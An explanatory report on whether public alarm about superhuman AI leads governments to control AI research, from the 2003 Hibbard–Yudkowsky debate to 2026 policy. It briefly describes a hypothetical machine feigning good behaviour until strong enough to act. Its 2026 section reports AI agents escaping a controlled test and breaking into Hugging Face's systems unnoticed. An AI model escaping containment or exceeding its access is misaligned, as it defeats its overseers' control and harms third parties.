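# Does public attention to superhuman AI lead to government control of AI research?

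## What is the question, and who first asked it?

Government control of AI research means that a state decides who may do the research, what they may build or what they may publish. Since the early 2000s, people who worry about advanced AI have asked whether such control would follow once the public took superhuman machines seriously. They had a practical reason to ask, because many of them worked for or supported small nonprofits trying to draw attention to the danger, and a law putting AI research under state control might stop those nonprofits from working at all.

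A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. The early movement called its arrival the Singularity, a hypothesised point at which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer forecast what will happen. The idea predates the movement. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that once a machine could improve its own intelligence, each improvement would help it make the next, and it would end up far more intelligent than any person (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

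AI is also a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian uses and military or harmful ones. Rockets are another example, since the same engine can launch a weather satellite or a warhead.

An AI safety nonprofit is a charity or foundation-funded organization that researches, tests for or campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded one of the earliest in 2000, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Much of the early argument about governments took place among its staff, supporters and critics.

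Public attention is only one possible cause of government control of AI research. An accident, or the technology's military or economic value, could also lead a government to take control, even without pressure from voters. These causes are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. A machine impressive enough to frighten the public will probably impress military leaders too.

### How far a government can go

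The early writers used "regulation" for almost anything a state might do, from sending an inspector to running a second Manhattan Project (the American programme that built the first atomic bombs). We can list these possibilities in rough order of how much control they take from researchers.

| Degree of involvement | Plain example | Does it count as control? |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | The US National Institutes of Health pays for medical research through grants | No |
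| Reporting duties | A factory has to tell a regulator which chemicals it releases | No |
| Testing | A drug company has to try a new medicine on volunteers and show officials the results | Only if a bad result stops the work or the release |
| Licensing | Nobody may run a nuclear power station without a permit | Yes |
| Secrecy | US law classifies certain information about nuclear weapons, whoever produces it | Yes |
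| Part-ownership | The US government took shares in General Motors in 2009 | Only if the shares bring a say over research |
| Full takeover | Britain nationalised its coal mines in 1947 | Yes |
| Prohibition | Many countries ban the cloning of human beings | Yes |

A government controls AI research when its officials can forbid the work and enforce that decision. Reporting rules and grant cuts don't meet this definition, because a company that must report its experiments can still run them, and a laboratory that loses a grant can look for money elsewhere. Licensing does, because an official can refuse the licence. Whether testing and part-ownership count depends on their terms. For example, a government that publishes a worrying test result but leaves the developer free to continue has intervened without taking control.

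This ordering of the tools is approximate, because a secrecy order can hurt an academic far more than a state shareholding hurts a company, and governments often use several tools together. The distinction between intervention and control still matters throughout this report, because the government is much more likely to do something about AI than to decide who may do AI research.

### The exchange of 2003

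In May 2003 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, posted *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) to two mailing lists where people discussed superhuman AI. It attacked the plans of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which had published a long document, *Creating Friendly AI*, on how to build a machine that would stay benevolent. *Creating Friendly AI* predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". It also treated such rules as unnecessary, arguing that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle the problem. Hibbard called this a fundamental error.

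Hibbard argued that individuals might have the breakthrough ideas, but the ideas would end up with whoever could pay for the largest computers. A corporation would then build a machine that pursued profit, and a government would build one that pursued political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement, acting through elected government and an agency that monitored AI development, could make these machines serve everyone else. He also thought governments might seize breakthrough research and forbid the researchers to publish, which he believed had happened to cryptographers in the 1970s.

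Yudkowsky (2003) replied within a day in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, so the danger was that someone would do it by accident. He argued that a fight over whose values the machine should have was therefore irrelevant, since nobody yet knew how to give it any values reliably. He also said he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless the researcher already understood the problem well enough to have written them unaided, so an inspector with a checklist would be no use.

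Yudkowsky then listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard was making and rejected all of them, including that AI would improve gradually across the whole of society and that government workers could look at a design and tell whether it was safe. But he conceded that he might leave a program to "ordinary politics" if it had large social effects and could not rapidly improve itself, so the two men were partly talking about different kinds of AI.

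Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher on the list, suggested that the real disagreement was between people who expected a "hard takeoff", in which one system advances rapidly after a radical insight, and people who expected a "soft takeoff", in which true AI arrives gradually. Hibbard agreed, and on 26 May he predicted that regulation would not matter if the Singularity came too quickly for anyone to act. But he wrote, "If the public and the government have enough time to react, they will."

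Hibbard argued that science fiction had already primed people to think of intelligent machines as dangerous. Once real machines began to surprise them, many would be frightened, and then politicians would get excited. Politicians would be no more willing to leave AI unregulated than nuclear power, and would have to choose between regulating it and banning it. Hibbard thought a ban was technically impossible and politically unlikely, because people would want the wealth and the relief from work. He could imagine the US government starting its own safe-AI project instead, whose scale should be judged against the federal budget, then about $2.3 trillion. He expected all this to be decades away, and thought regulating AI as it was in 2003 would be counter-productive.

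The nuclear comparison is too weak for Hibbard's argument. The US government took control of atomic energy in the 1940s because of the bomb, long before nuclear power faced mass opposition. Strict control of reactors is therefore poor evidence that fear among voters produces strict control, since the military value of nuclear technology explains it at least as well.

Yudkowsky claimed that every advocate of regulation he had met had failed this challenge: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The regulation also had to improve the chances of a safe Singularity if the government tried to enforce it. Hibbard admitted that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement, but he tried to answer.

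His draft applied to any artifact that learns, meaning that its responses change over time, and that can perform at least N mathematical operations per second. He guessed that N might be 10^15, a figure meant to exclude ordinary software and include anything significantly more intelligent than a person. The draft required such a machine to have human happiness as its only initial goal. Experts in human behaviour would train it to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Harmless programs above the limit could apply for exemptions, subject to inspection.

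Hibbard described two enforcement regimes. Under the strict one, only a government project could build learning machines above the limit. The less strict one also allowed licensed private projects, with inspectors embedded in their design teams. In both cases, the National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee the review of designs. To catch violators, he suggested using the fact that few factories make computer chips. Manufacturers could build in a mechanism that detects when many powerful chips are working together on one problem and shuts them down unless they have an inspection certificate. Alternatively, they could supply the most powerful chips only to inspected computing centres. He expected machine intelligence to appear first in something like a national supercomputing facility, and a project of that size is hard to hide.

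Yudkowsky objected to the goal rather than the enforcement. He argued, in a passage Hibbard quoted the next day, that a machine told to maximise signs of happiness could satisfy the rule with a euphoria drug, or with vast numbers of microscopic mannequins. It would appear to behave until it was strong enough to replace people with the mannequins. Hibbard's answer began from the premise that intelligence means using a model of the world to predict long-term effects. That does not obviously help, since a machine could foresee the mannequins and still want them. Yudkowsky was blunter about politics, writing that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows".

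That objection is a good one against the happiness clause, but it barely affects the computing threshold, the inspected centres or the control of chips. Yudkowsky himself eventually proposed measures similar to these. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he calls for a law and a treaty to halt the escalation of AI capabilities. The expensive specialised chips would be kept in a limited number of data centres and run only under international supervision. He adds that some politicians have turned out to be a lot more sensible than the angry libertarian literature of his youth had led him to believe.

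In the 2003 exchange, Hibbard forecast that governments would act, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would do any good. Both could be right, since they mostly weren't disagreeing about whether governments would act. A frightened legislature might pass a law that greatly affects whoever is doing research at the time without improving safety.

### From the Singularity Summit to LessWrong

For some years the subject stayed at the edge of the movement. In May 2006 Stanford University hosted the Singularity Summit, a conference on superhuman AI. Hibbard (2006), in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, complained that none of the speakers seemed likely to argue for regulating intelligent machines. The inventor Ray Kurzweil favoured rules for biotechnology and nanotechnology but doubted that they could work for AI. The environmental writer Bill McKibben wanted a total prohibition, and Yudkowsky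 had only contempt for regulation. On the same day Hibbard (2006), in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asked whether the Institute meant to build AI before anyone else and have it take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked, how would anyone enforce its design without government action?

Yudkowsky (2006) gave part of an answer in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter written for a book published in 2008. In its tenth section he dismissed plans that need everybody to cooperate. He thought plans that need a majority of voters, legislators or countries can work, but take decades of movement-building and a lot of luck. Ordinarily, he found it more plausible that one well-funded group could do the job itself. On this view, an AI safety nonprofit needs money and talent far more than it needs public support.

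The same chapter discusses restricting supercomputers. Yudkowsky thought the benefit dubious and expected the entire AI community to fight such a proposal. He said he would not spend much effort fighting it himself, because he did not expect the people building safe AI to need the biggest machines. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on plutonium and enriched uranium, but the computer chips used for AI were already in everyone's wristwatch and dishwasher.

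Hibbard had named James Hughes, a sociologist who directed the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, as the obvious person to make the case for regulation. Hughes spoke at the next Summit, in San Francisco on 8 September 2007. His talk, *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes, 2007), covered much of the table above. He suggested that people might need a licence to run an advanced AI system that was as dangerous as a car, just as they need one to drive. If only governments should own nuclear weapons, he said, perhaps only governments should own superintelligences above a certain level. Some kinds of technology might need a ban. He added that a 1996 export-control agreement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, already restricted trade in supercomputers and cryptographic software, and that hardly anyone in the movement was talking to the officials who ran such schemes. Hughes was advising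 governments on what they should do, and he didn't predict what would make them do it.

The forecast reappeared in March 2010 on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had founded. A user called NancyLebovitz asked, *Is independent AI research likely to continue to be legal?* She wrote that very few people took the risks seriously, but that this might change. She said she was not recommending government control, only noting that it could happen, and she wondered whether the Institute or the site's readers should prepare for it.

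The first commenter to reply had never seen science fiction in which anyone outlawed AI research before it did actual harm. The commenter expected the same in reality and thought AI was an unlikely subject for a moral panic. Another commenter objected to using fiction as evidence and thought a panic was likely, because the public would hear that "these guys are making Terminator". Lebovitz mostly agreed with the first commenter. She said that laws against hypothetical harms don't usually pass, and that AI research wasn't fun enough to think about to set off a panic.

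Another participant offered two counterexamples, witchcraft and the labelling of genetically modified food. Both are stronger than they first appear, because societies did punish witches for harm they had not caused, and food labelling became a political cause without any deaths to prompt it. Lebovitz accepted both but guessed that overreaction to rare real events was more common, as with the treatment of travellers and suspects after the attacks of 11 September 2001. She could not prove this, and nobody in the thread tried to count cases.

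In her own scenario, which fell between the hypothetical and the catastrophic, a self-improving program broke the financial markets. Governments might respond only by protecting the markets, or AI might become an issue in itself. She doubted whether AI could do serious harm that society would then recover from. This is a gap in the theory that laws follow accidents, because no legislature would survive to pass laws if the first real accident with a superintelligence were also the last.

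The thread also spelled out what legislation would mean for the Institute. One commenter explained that Lebovitz was not proposing laws as a cure for dangerous AI. Her point was that laws would change the research landscape and make it harder for the Institute to continue its work. "Bingo", she answered. The commenter nevertheless thought such laws too unlikely to deserve time that could go to the Institute's main goals. (The same circle argued separately about whether the Institute should keep its work secret and whether it should seek government money.)

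### States that want the technology for themselves

Nearly all the writers discussed so far pictured the government as uninvolved in AI until something alarmed it. After 2010, several authors started from the possibility that governments would want the technology.

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, agreed that fear might bring regulation. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) identified two such fears, of uncontrollable machines and of robots on the battlefield, and considered both overblown. But he thought military rivalry would defeat any serious attempt at restraint, because no great power would give up research its weapons depended on. The United States, for example, had ten Predator drones in use in 2001 and 180 at the end of 2007. He expected that if scientists swore an oath to abandon dangerous AI work, many governments would not let them keep it. He recommended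 that the US government fund safe AI through grants, modestly at first, with panels of scientists choosing the projects as they do in medicine.

McGinnis based part of his case on the difficulty of policing AI research. A nuclear bomb takes large installations, whereas "Artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage." That was reasonable to believe in 2010, and Yudkowsky had believed something similar. It no longer describes the most capable systems, which need huge numbers of specialised chips. Hibbard's guess about large, conspicuous facilities was more accurate, and the need for them makes state control more practical than McGinnis allowed.

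In a 2011 paper on arms races, Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Stuart Armstrong of the company InhibOx took the military argument further. They reasoned that if AI speeds up all other research, a country with a lead of a few months could get several generations of technology ahead, perhaps far enough to disarm its nuclear rivals safely. States that saw this would have strong incentives to push the research forward "and to ensure government control" over any system capable of an intelligence explosion. Shulman and Armstrong were much more doubtful about bans, because AI's everyday benefits are so large that an outright ban would seem to require strong evidence of a very high near-term risk.

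The view that governments would take control in the name of security also appeared on LessWrong. *AI Policy?*, a discussion prompted partly by Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013, opened with the guess that if the US government were convinced an AI project was dangerous, it would find a way to shut the project down, cite national security and get away with it. Large companies might lobby against this or move their AI work abroad. A sceptic replied that programming needs only an ordinary computer, so no government could stop people from doing AI research in secret. *Regulation and AI risk*, an overview of the early literature, describes several advocates of regulation as vague on the details, although Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox proposed in 2012 that review boards vet AI projects as they already vet medical experiments.

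Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the idea its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He observed that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for promising AI projects, presumably because almost nobody thought superintelligence was near. If respected scientists came to believe that it was, the agencies would probably start to monitor the relevant groups, and a state might nationalise any project that made enough progress. Political leaders who became convinced of the danger might also regulate or outlaw civilian work in sensitive areas. Unlike Hibbard, Bostrom gives the general public almost no role. His account depends on what scientists, spies and leaders believe, so a government could take control before most voters had thought about the matter.

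### Four predictions

None of these authors had much evidence, and most argued from one or two analogies. But their claims are specific enough to check against how governments have treated AI and earlier technologies.

1. Public alarm is enough to bring control. Hibbard expected elected governments to restrict AI once machines frightened many people, whether or not anyone had been hurt. A long period of public concern in which governments pass nothing binding would count against him.
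2. Governments wait for real harm. This was the majority view in the 2010 thread, and it implies that binding rules follow visible damage and that warnings alone produce very little. Binding laws with no accident behind them would count against it.
3. Military or economic value decides how far a government goes. Shulman and Armstrong and Bostrom expected states to take charge of a technology that promised a decisive advantage, and McGinnis expected them at least to refuse to give it up. On this view secrecy and takeover should cluster in fields with military uses, even where the public knows little about them. A government that left a decisive weapon in private hands, or took over a field with no strategic value, would be a counterexample.
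4. Intervention makes life harder for independent nonprofits. This was Lebovitz's worry about the Institute. It fails if governments exempt such groups from the rules, pay for their work or ask them to help with enforcement.

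## When does public attention make governments act?

Hibbard expected frightened voters to spur politicians to write binding rules. Political scientists have studied this sequence since the 1970s and have found many points at which it can stop.

People's opinion on an issue is different from its salience, which is how much weight they give it against other issues. A voter may want strict rules for AI and still choose a candidate because of petrol prices. The candidate then has little reason to do anything about AI.

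### Why alarm fades

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that Americans rarely stay interested in a domestic problem for long enough to solve it. He described a cycle with five stages:

1. A bad situation exists, and some experts are alarmed, but the public isn't paying attention.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which is also confident that the government can fix the problem quickly.
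3. People learn that a solution would cost a lot of money, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem. For example, cars cause smog, but millions of people want to drive.
4. Some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the subject and others get bored. A newer issue takes its place.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, although the agencies and programmes that the government created during the alarm usually survive.

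Downs expected only some problems to follow this path. The most likely are those that hurt a minority (usually less than 15% of the population), that come from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that are not exciting or no longer exciting. Superhuman AI fits this description only partly. Many people benefit from AI products, but the danger, if real, threatens everyone, and each new model gives journalists something new to write about. The public is therefore less likely to get bored with superhuman AI than with a problem such as poor bus services.

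Downs left it unclear whether governments act before the public loses interest. The timing matters because an agency founded at the height of public alarm can keep working for decades. Peters and Hogwood (1985) examined this question in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*. They counted every recorded creation, replacement and abolition of a US federal body from March 1933 to July 1982, 2,071 in all, and compared them with 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem.

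In seven of twelve policy areas, the busiest decade for government reorganisation was also the decade of greatest public concern. In four others it was the decade after, and the government moved first only in welfare. The pattern was weaker for the creation of entirely new bodies, which peaked before public concern in three areas. Activity fell after each peak but did not return to its old level. In the five areas where Peters and Hogwood made the comparison, it averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before.

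This is decent evidence that public alarm leads to new institutions. But a decade is a crude unit, since an agency founded in 1971 and a wave of concern in 1979 would count as simultaneous. The count also treats an office that hands out grants the same as one that can shut down a factory, so it can't show whether attention leads to control.

### Why some alarms become laws

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed health and transport specialists in Washington for his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He concluded that major policy change usually requires three separate "streams" to meet. Officials have to see a situation as a problem, specialists need a workable proposal, and the politics must be favourable, perhaps because of an election or a shift in the national mood. These conditions usually coincide only briefly, and often someone who has promoted the proposal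 for years uses that time to present it to officials as the solution to the problem.

American drug law is a good example. Officials drafted a stricter food and drug bill in 1933, and Congress argued about it for five years. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred people. Congress passed the bill in 1938 and added a requirement that companies show a drug is safe before they sell it.

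If Kingdon is right, public alarm will lead only to speeches when no one has a proposal, and whoever has a draft ready before a crisis will have a lot of influence over what the government does afterwards. A frightened legislature without a good draft may adopt a bad one. Yudkowsky's demand in 2003 for one specific, enforceable regulation was therefore practical.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or shows that greater harm is possible, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. Such an event gives campaigners evidence that their opponents can't easily dismiss and makes the subject harder to keep off the agenda. Birkland found that a disaster influences policy more when an organised group is ready to use it. Seismologists and engineers pushed Congress towards preventing earthquake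 damage. Hurricanes had no comparable group of experts, and Congress mostly discussed relief.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained why policy can stay the same for decades and then change within a few years. They argued that legislators can follow only a few subjects at a time, so they leave the rest to small groups of officials, specialists and companies. Each group protects its position by presenting its work favourably. Critics who can't win inside the group try to change how people see the work and take the matter to a court or another committee. Success attracts more critics, and the old arrangement can collapse quickly. Baumgartner and Jones therefore expected policy to show long periods of small adjustments and a few very large changes.

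Baumgartner and Jones also found that attention can help an industry. When Americans were enthusiastic about civilian nuclear power in the 1950s, the government built institutions to promote it, and the critics came later. If the public becomes interested in AI because it expects cures and wealth, the government could subsidize AI rather than restrict it.

### Business influence and emergency powers

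Companies often have the most influence over rules that get little public attention. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compares the politics of corporate takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Company managers generally got the rules they wanted while public attention was low, because legislators relied on their expertise and didn't have to worry about voters. When the public started to care, politicians had a reason to overrule the managers. If Culpepper is right, public attention will weaken companies' influence, and they will regain it if attention fades.

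In securitisation theory, officials raise the alarm themselves instead of responding to public concern. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). An official or another influential person declares that something threatens the survival of the state or of something else people value. If the relevant audience accepts this, the government can use measures that would normally be unacceptable, such as secrecy or rule by decree. That audience may be a few legislators or generals, so the public doesn't have to be involved.

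This theory could explain a government takeover of AI research better than the other accounts, which mostly concern ordinary laws. But it is hard to test, because researchers often treat the government getting its powers as evidence that an audience accepted the threat, which makes the theory almost impossible to disprove.

### Does opinion change policy?

In 2003, the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed statistical research on whether public opinion affects policy, using studies drawn from major journals and literature reviews. About three-quarters of the tests in these studies found an effect, and at least a third found one of substantial importance. Opinion had more effect on issues that were salient to the public. It still had an effect when researchers accounted for the influence of political organisations and elites.

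These results seem to support Hibbard, but they may depend on which issues researchers choose. Pollsters tend to ask about subjects that are already in the news, so a study that begins with polls will leave out most of what governments do. *Democracy's Denominator* began with hundreds of issues on the US national agenda from 1947 to 2000 and then looked for matching opinion data. Across that wider range, opinion had little or no relationship with policy.

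*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) estimates the separate influence of middle-income people, people richer than 90% of the population, and organised interest groups on US national policy. It uses 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes, and data on whether the government made each change within four years. Middle-income people had almost no influence of their own. A change had about an 18% chance of adoption when one in five affluent people supported it, and about a 45% chance when four in five did.

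Several political scientists objected. Omar Bashir (2015) pointed out that the statistical model explained little of the variation in outcomes and could easily miss the influence of ordinary people because their views were so similar to those of the affluent. Peter Enns (2015) argued that when the two groups' views move together, ordinary people get much of what they want even if politicians listen only to the rich. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions, and that the rich got their way on 53% of those.

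The replies seriously weaken the claim that ordinary Americans have no influence, but they don't show that popular proposals usually become law. In the same data, changes that four in five Americans supported happened only about 43% of the time. Gilens and Page measured what people wanted but not how much they cared, so their result is weak evidence about an issue that suddenly dominates politics.

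### The bans on geoengineering

Geoengineering frightened people before anyone was using it much, so it can show what effect alarm has without an accident. It means changing the climate on a large scale, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to block some sunlight. Weather modification is more local, and its most common method is cloud seeding, releasing particles, usually silver iodide, into clouds to produce rain or snow.

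The white streaks behind aircraft form when jet exhaust meets cold air. The "chemtrails" theory holds that they are chemicals the government sprays in secret. In a 2016 survey of 1,000 Americans, Dustin Tingley and Gernot Wagner found that about 10% thought the theory completely true and a further 20 to 30% thought it somewhat true.

Tennessee passed the first state ban in April 2024. Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 709* (2024) forbids releasing chemicals, other substances or equipment into the atmosphere with the "express purpose" of affecting temperature, weather or the intensity of sunlight. Its preamble claims that "it is documented" that the federal government may conduct such experiments, and adds that the risks are not well understood, but it doesn't mention any accident. Legislators called the bill environmental protection, although several news outlets connected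 it with chemtrails, according to WDEF's *Tennessee bill seeks to ban chemical-based weather modification*.

Florida followed with almost the same wording. The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to geoengineering and weather modification activities* (2025) makes violations a felony, with fines of up to $100,000 and, for pilots, up to five years in prison. Airports must report monthly on aircraft equipped for the banned activities, and the state must provide an online form for citizens to report suspected violations. EHN's *Florida moves to criminalize climate engineering and chemical weather experiments* described the bill as a response to rising public concern.

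Neither law exempts research. A scientist who sprayed sea salt over the Florida coast to make clouds brighter would commit a felony, however small the experiment. Computer models, laboratory work and balloons that only take measurements remain legal, because they release nothing for a forbidden purpose. A scientist who released a harmless gas only to see how it spreads could argue that the release was legal too. The bans are government control as this report defines it, but only over outdoor experiments.

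Florida had very little research to stop. It had required a licence for weather modification since 1957, and the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025) notes that nobody had applied for one in ten years. The new law abolished the licences and the environment department's duty to study weather modification, though Senate staff found no sign that the department had ever studied it. According to Local 10's *Florida Senate passes weather manipulation bill* (2025), the bill's sponsor, Ileana Garcia, said that Florida had to act because there were no federal guidelines. A 1972 federal law does require people to report weather modification in advance, but doesn't forbid it.

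Downs's theory explains why the alarm didn't fade before the vote. People lose interest when they see what they would have to give up for a solution, and most Floridians had to give up nothing for this one. Kingdon's account also fits, because Tennessee had already produced a text that Florida could copy. Florida's sudden ban after 68 years of licensing resembles the pattern that Baumgartner and Jones described. Culpepper's theory is hard to apply because there was almost no local industry to defeat. Securitisation theory fits poorly because legislators used ordinary committees and votes and gave nobody emergency powers.

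Wyoming's water managers use cloud seeding against drought, and in February 2026 the state's House rejected a ban by 38 votes to 24, according to Wyoming Public Media's *‘Chemtrail’ legislation ban is nixed, but cloud seeding approval moves forward* (2026). But in 2025 opponents had already ended the state's cloud seeding by aircraft and its funding for seeding from the ground.

A lack of users doesn't guarantee a ban either. The Florida Senate analysis lists eight other states where legislators introduced similar bills in 2023 and 2024. Only one of them, Texas, was among the nine states with active cloud-seeding programmes, but only Tennessee had a ban by the end of 2024.

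The two bans count against the view that governments wait for real harm, but they support only a weak form of Hibbard's prediction. We don't know how much attention the public paid to the subject, so a few determined believers may have persuaded legislators while most voters ignored it. A ban on something nobody in the state is doing also has few opponents, whereas a ban on advanced AI research would hurt large companies and their customers, and the armed forces would probably object too.

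### Separating attention from accidents

The causes of most laws on dangerous technology are harder to separate. In 1937, a medicine killed a hundred people, which horrified the public and also showed officials that the existing law was too weak. Congress then passed a new law, but we can't tell from the timing alone whether it acted because of angry voters, what its own experts had learned, or both.

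New laws can coincide with public attention even when attention doesn't cause them. In a hypothetical country, legislators ignore the public and act only on reports from their inspectors. Over fifty years the country has ten serious accidents, each in a different year. Each accident gets heavy news coverage and also leads to an alarming report, and the legislators respond to five of the reports with new laws. A researcher who sees only the newspapers and the laws will find five laws in the ten years of high attention and none in the other forty, and will wrongly conclude that public attention produced them.

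Officials and the public learn about Birkland's focusing events at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether public attention or the event itself made the government act. The same problem affects Peters and Hogwood's data, in which 61% of all changes to defence organisations happened in the 1940s, when the public also cared most about defence. The government would have reorganised its forces for the Second World War whatever the polls showed.

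One solution is to compare equally bad events that got different amounts of attention. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg (2007) did this for about 5,000 natural disasters around the world between 1968 and 2002. The US government was less likely to send relief when the Olympic Games or other big stories left less room for a disaster on American television news, though this timing was unrelated to how bad the disaster was. A disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of American aid.

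So attention can change what a government does even when the danger is the same. But disaster relief is cheap and has few opponents, like Florida's ban on cloud seeding. The effect could be much smaller when a government must act against a powerful industry.

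## What did governments do as attention to AI risk grew, from 2023 to 2026?

Between 2023 and 2026, governments took many measures in response to growing concern about AI, but very few let officials stop research. The US federal government went from a compulsory reporting rule to voluntary promises. The European Union and several American states passed binding laws, which mostly cover models that companies release to customers.

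Governments mainly targeted frontier developers, the companies training the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Public attention to these companies rose sharply twice. The first rise followed OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and two open letters about the dangers of AI in the spring of 2023.

The second came in 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to use. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone.

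| Date | What happened | Lag | Did it bind anyone? | Research or products? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden ordered developers to report large training runs and safety tests | 11 months after ChatGPT, 7 after the first letter | Yes, until January 2025 | Research, but only through reports |
| January 2025 | President Trump revoked Biden's order | No new alarm; he had promised it before his election | It ended a duty | Research |
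| September 2025 | California required safety plans and incident reports | 34 months after ChatGPT | Yes, from January 2026 | Mostly products |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signed a similar law | 3 years after ChatGPT | Yes, from January 2027 | Mostly products |
| August 2026 | The EU gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models | 44 months after ChatGPT | Yes | Products |
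| 29 September 2026 | AI companies signed a White House accord | 11 weeks after the break-in, about 3 after the resignation | No | Both |
| 4 October 2026 | Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" | 12 weeks and about 4 | No | Neither so far |
| 13 October 2026 | The Justice Department created its own task force | 13 weeks and about 5 | Only the department's own staff | Neither |
| 3 November 2026 | Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centres | Opposition had grown all year | Yes | The buildings that both need |
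| 3 December 2026 | Officials and companies set deadlines for the accord | 20 weeks and about 12 | No | Both |

The quickest responses were voluntary, while most of the binding laws took years, partly because a president can arrange a signing ceremony in weeks but a legislature has to agree on a text and give companies time to comply. So it is too early to say that the alarm of 2026 will lead only to promises.

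### The response to ChatGPT

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published a letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No government ordered a pause. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

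Joe Biden's executive order followed in October. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct private industry, to make companies tell the government when they trained a very large model and what their safety tests found. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations in total, which was more than anyone was publicly known to have used for a single model. Hibbard's 2003 draft had instead limited speed to 10^15 operations per second. A single high-end AI chip can now reach that speed, while thousands of such chips would need months to reach Biden's threshold.

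This was only a reporting requirement, so it fell short of government control. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

No serious AI accident had happened by October 2023, so public attention is the best explanation for the timing of Biden's order. But rivalry with China had already led Biden's officials to impose stricter rules in October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, when few voters were thinking about AI. Those rules restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. They can prevent research, although only in foreign laboratories, and Trump has since loosened some of them.

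In Europe, attention changed a law that the European Commission had already proposed. The AI Act, as proposed in April 2021, mostly concerned particular uses such as hiring and policing. After ChatGPT's release, legislators added duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the largest models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

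The duties began in August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order it to withdraw a model from the European market. These powers give officials control over what companies can sell in Europe but much less control over research, because the Act exempts models built only for science and most work done before a model goes on the market.

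American states also passed laws without waiting for an accident, but the strictest proposals didn't become law. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down completely. Large AI companies and investors fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law that requires the biggest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and bars them from punishing employees who warn about catastrophic risks.

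New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. Illinois first regulated particular uses of AI. It banned AI therapists in August 2025, and since January 2026 its civil rights law has forbidden employers to use AI that discriminates.

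These laws count against the view that governments wait for real harm before acting. They also fit Culpepper's account of business influence, because legislators responded to concern about AI and companies then persuaded governors to remove the parts that would have let officials stop a release.

### A break-in and a resignation

According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, AI agents escaped from a controlled test at another company and hacked into Hugging Face's systems, and at first neither company knew. Nobody was injured. This sudden failure resembles what Birkland calls a focusing event, a sudden event that draws attention to a problem.

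Yet attention seems to have risen most in September. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to coordinate the speed of its progress. Coxon had just resigned. Another Anthropic scientist, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants AI development to slow down, collected some of the results in Washington for his newsletter, thezvi. Nate Soares of MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, had planned to meet one member of Congress, but about six came in during the meeting and asked questions such as how much time was left. Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had taken the risk of extinction seriously since reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares.

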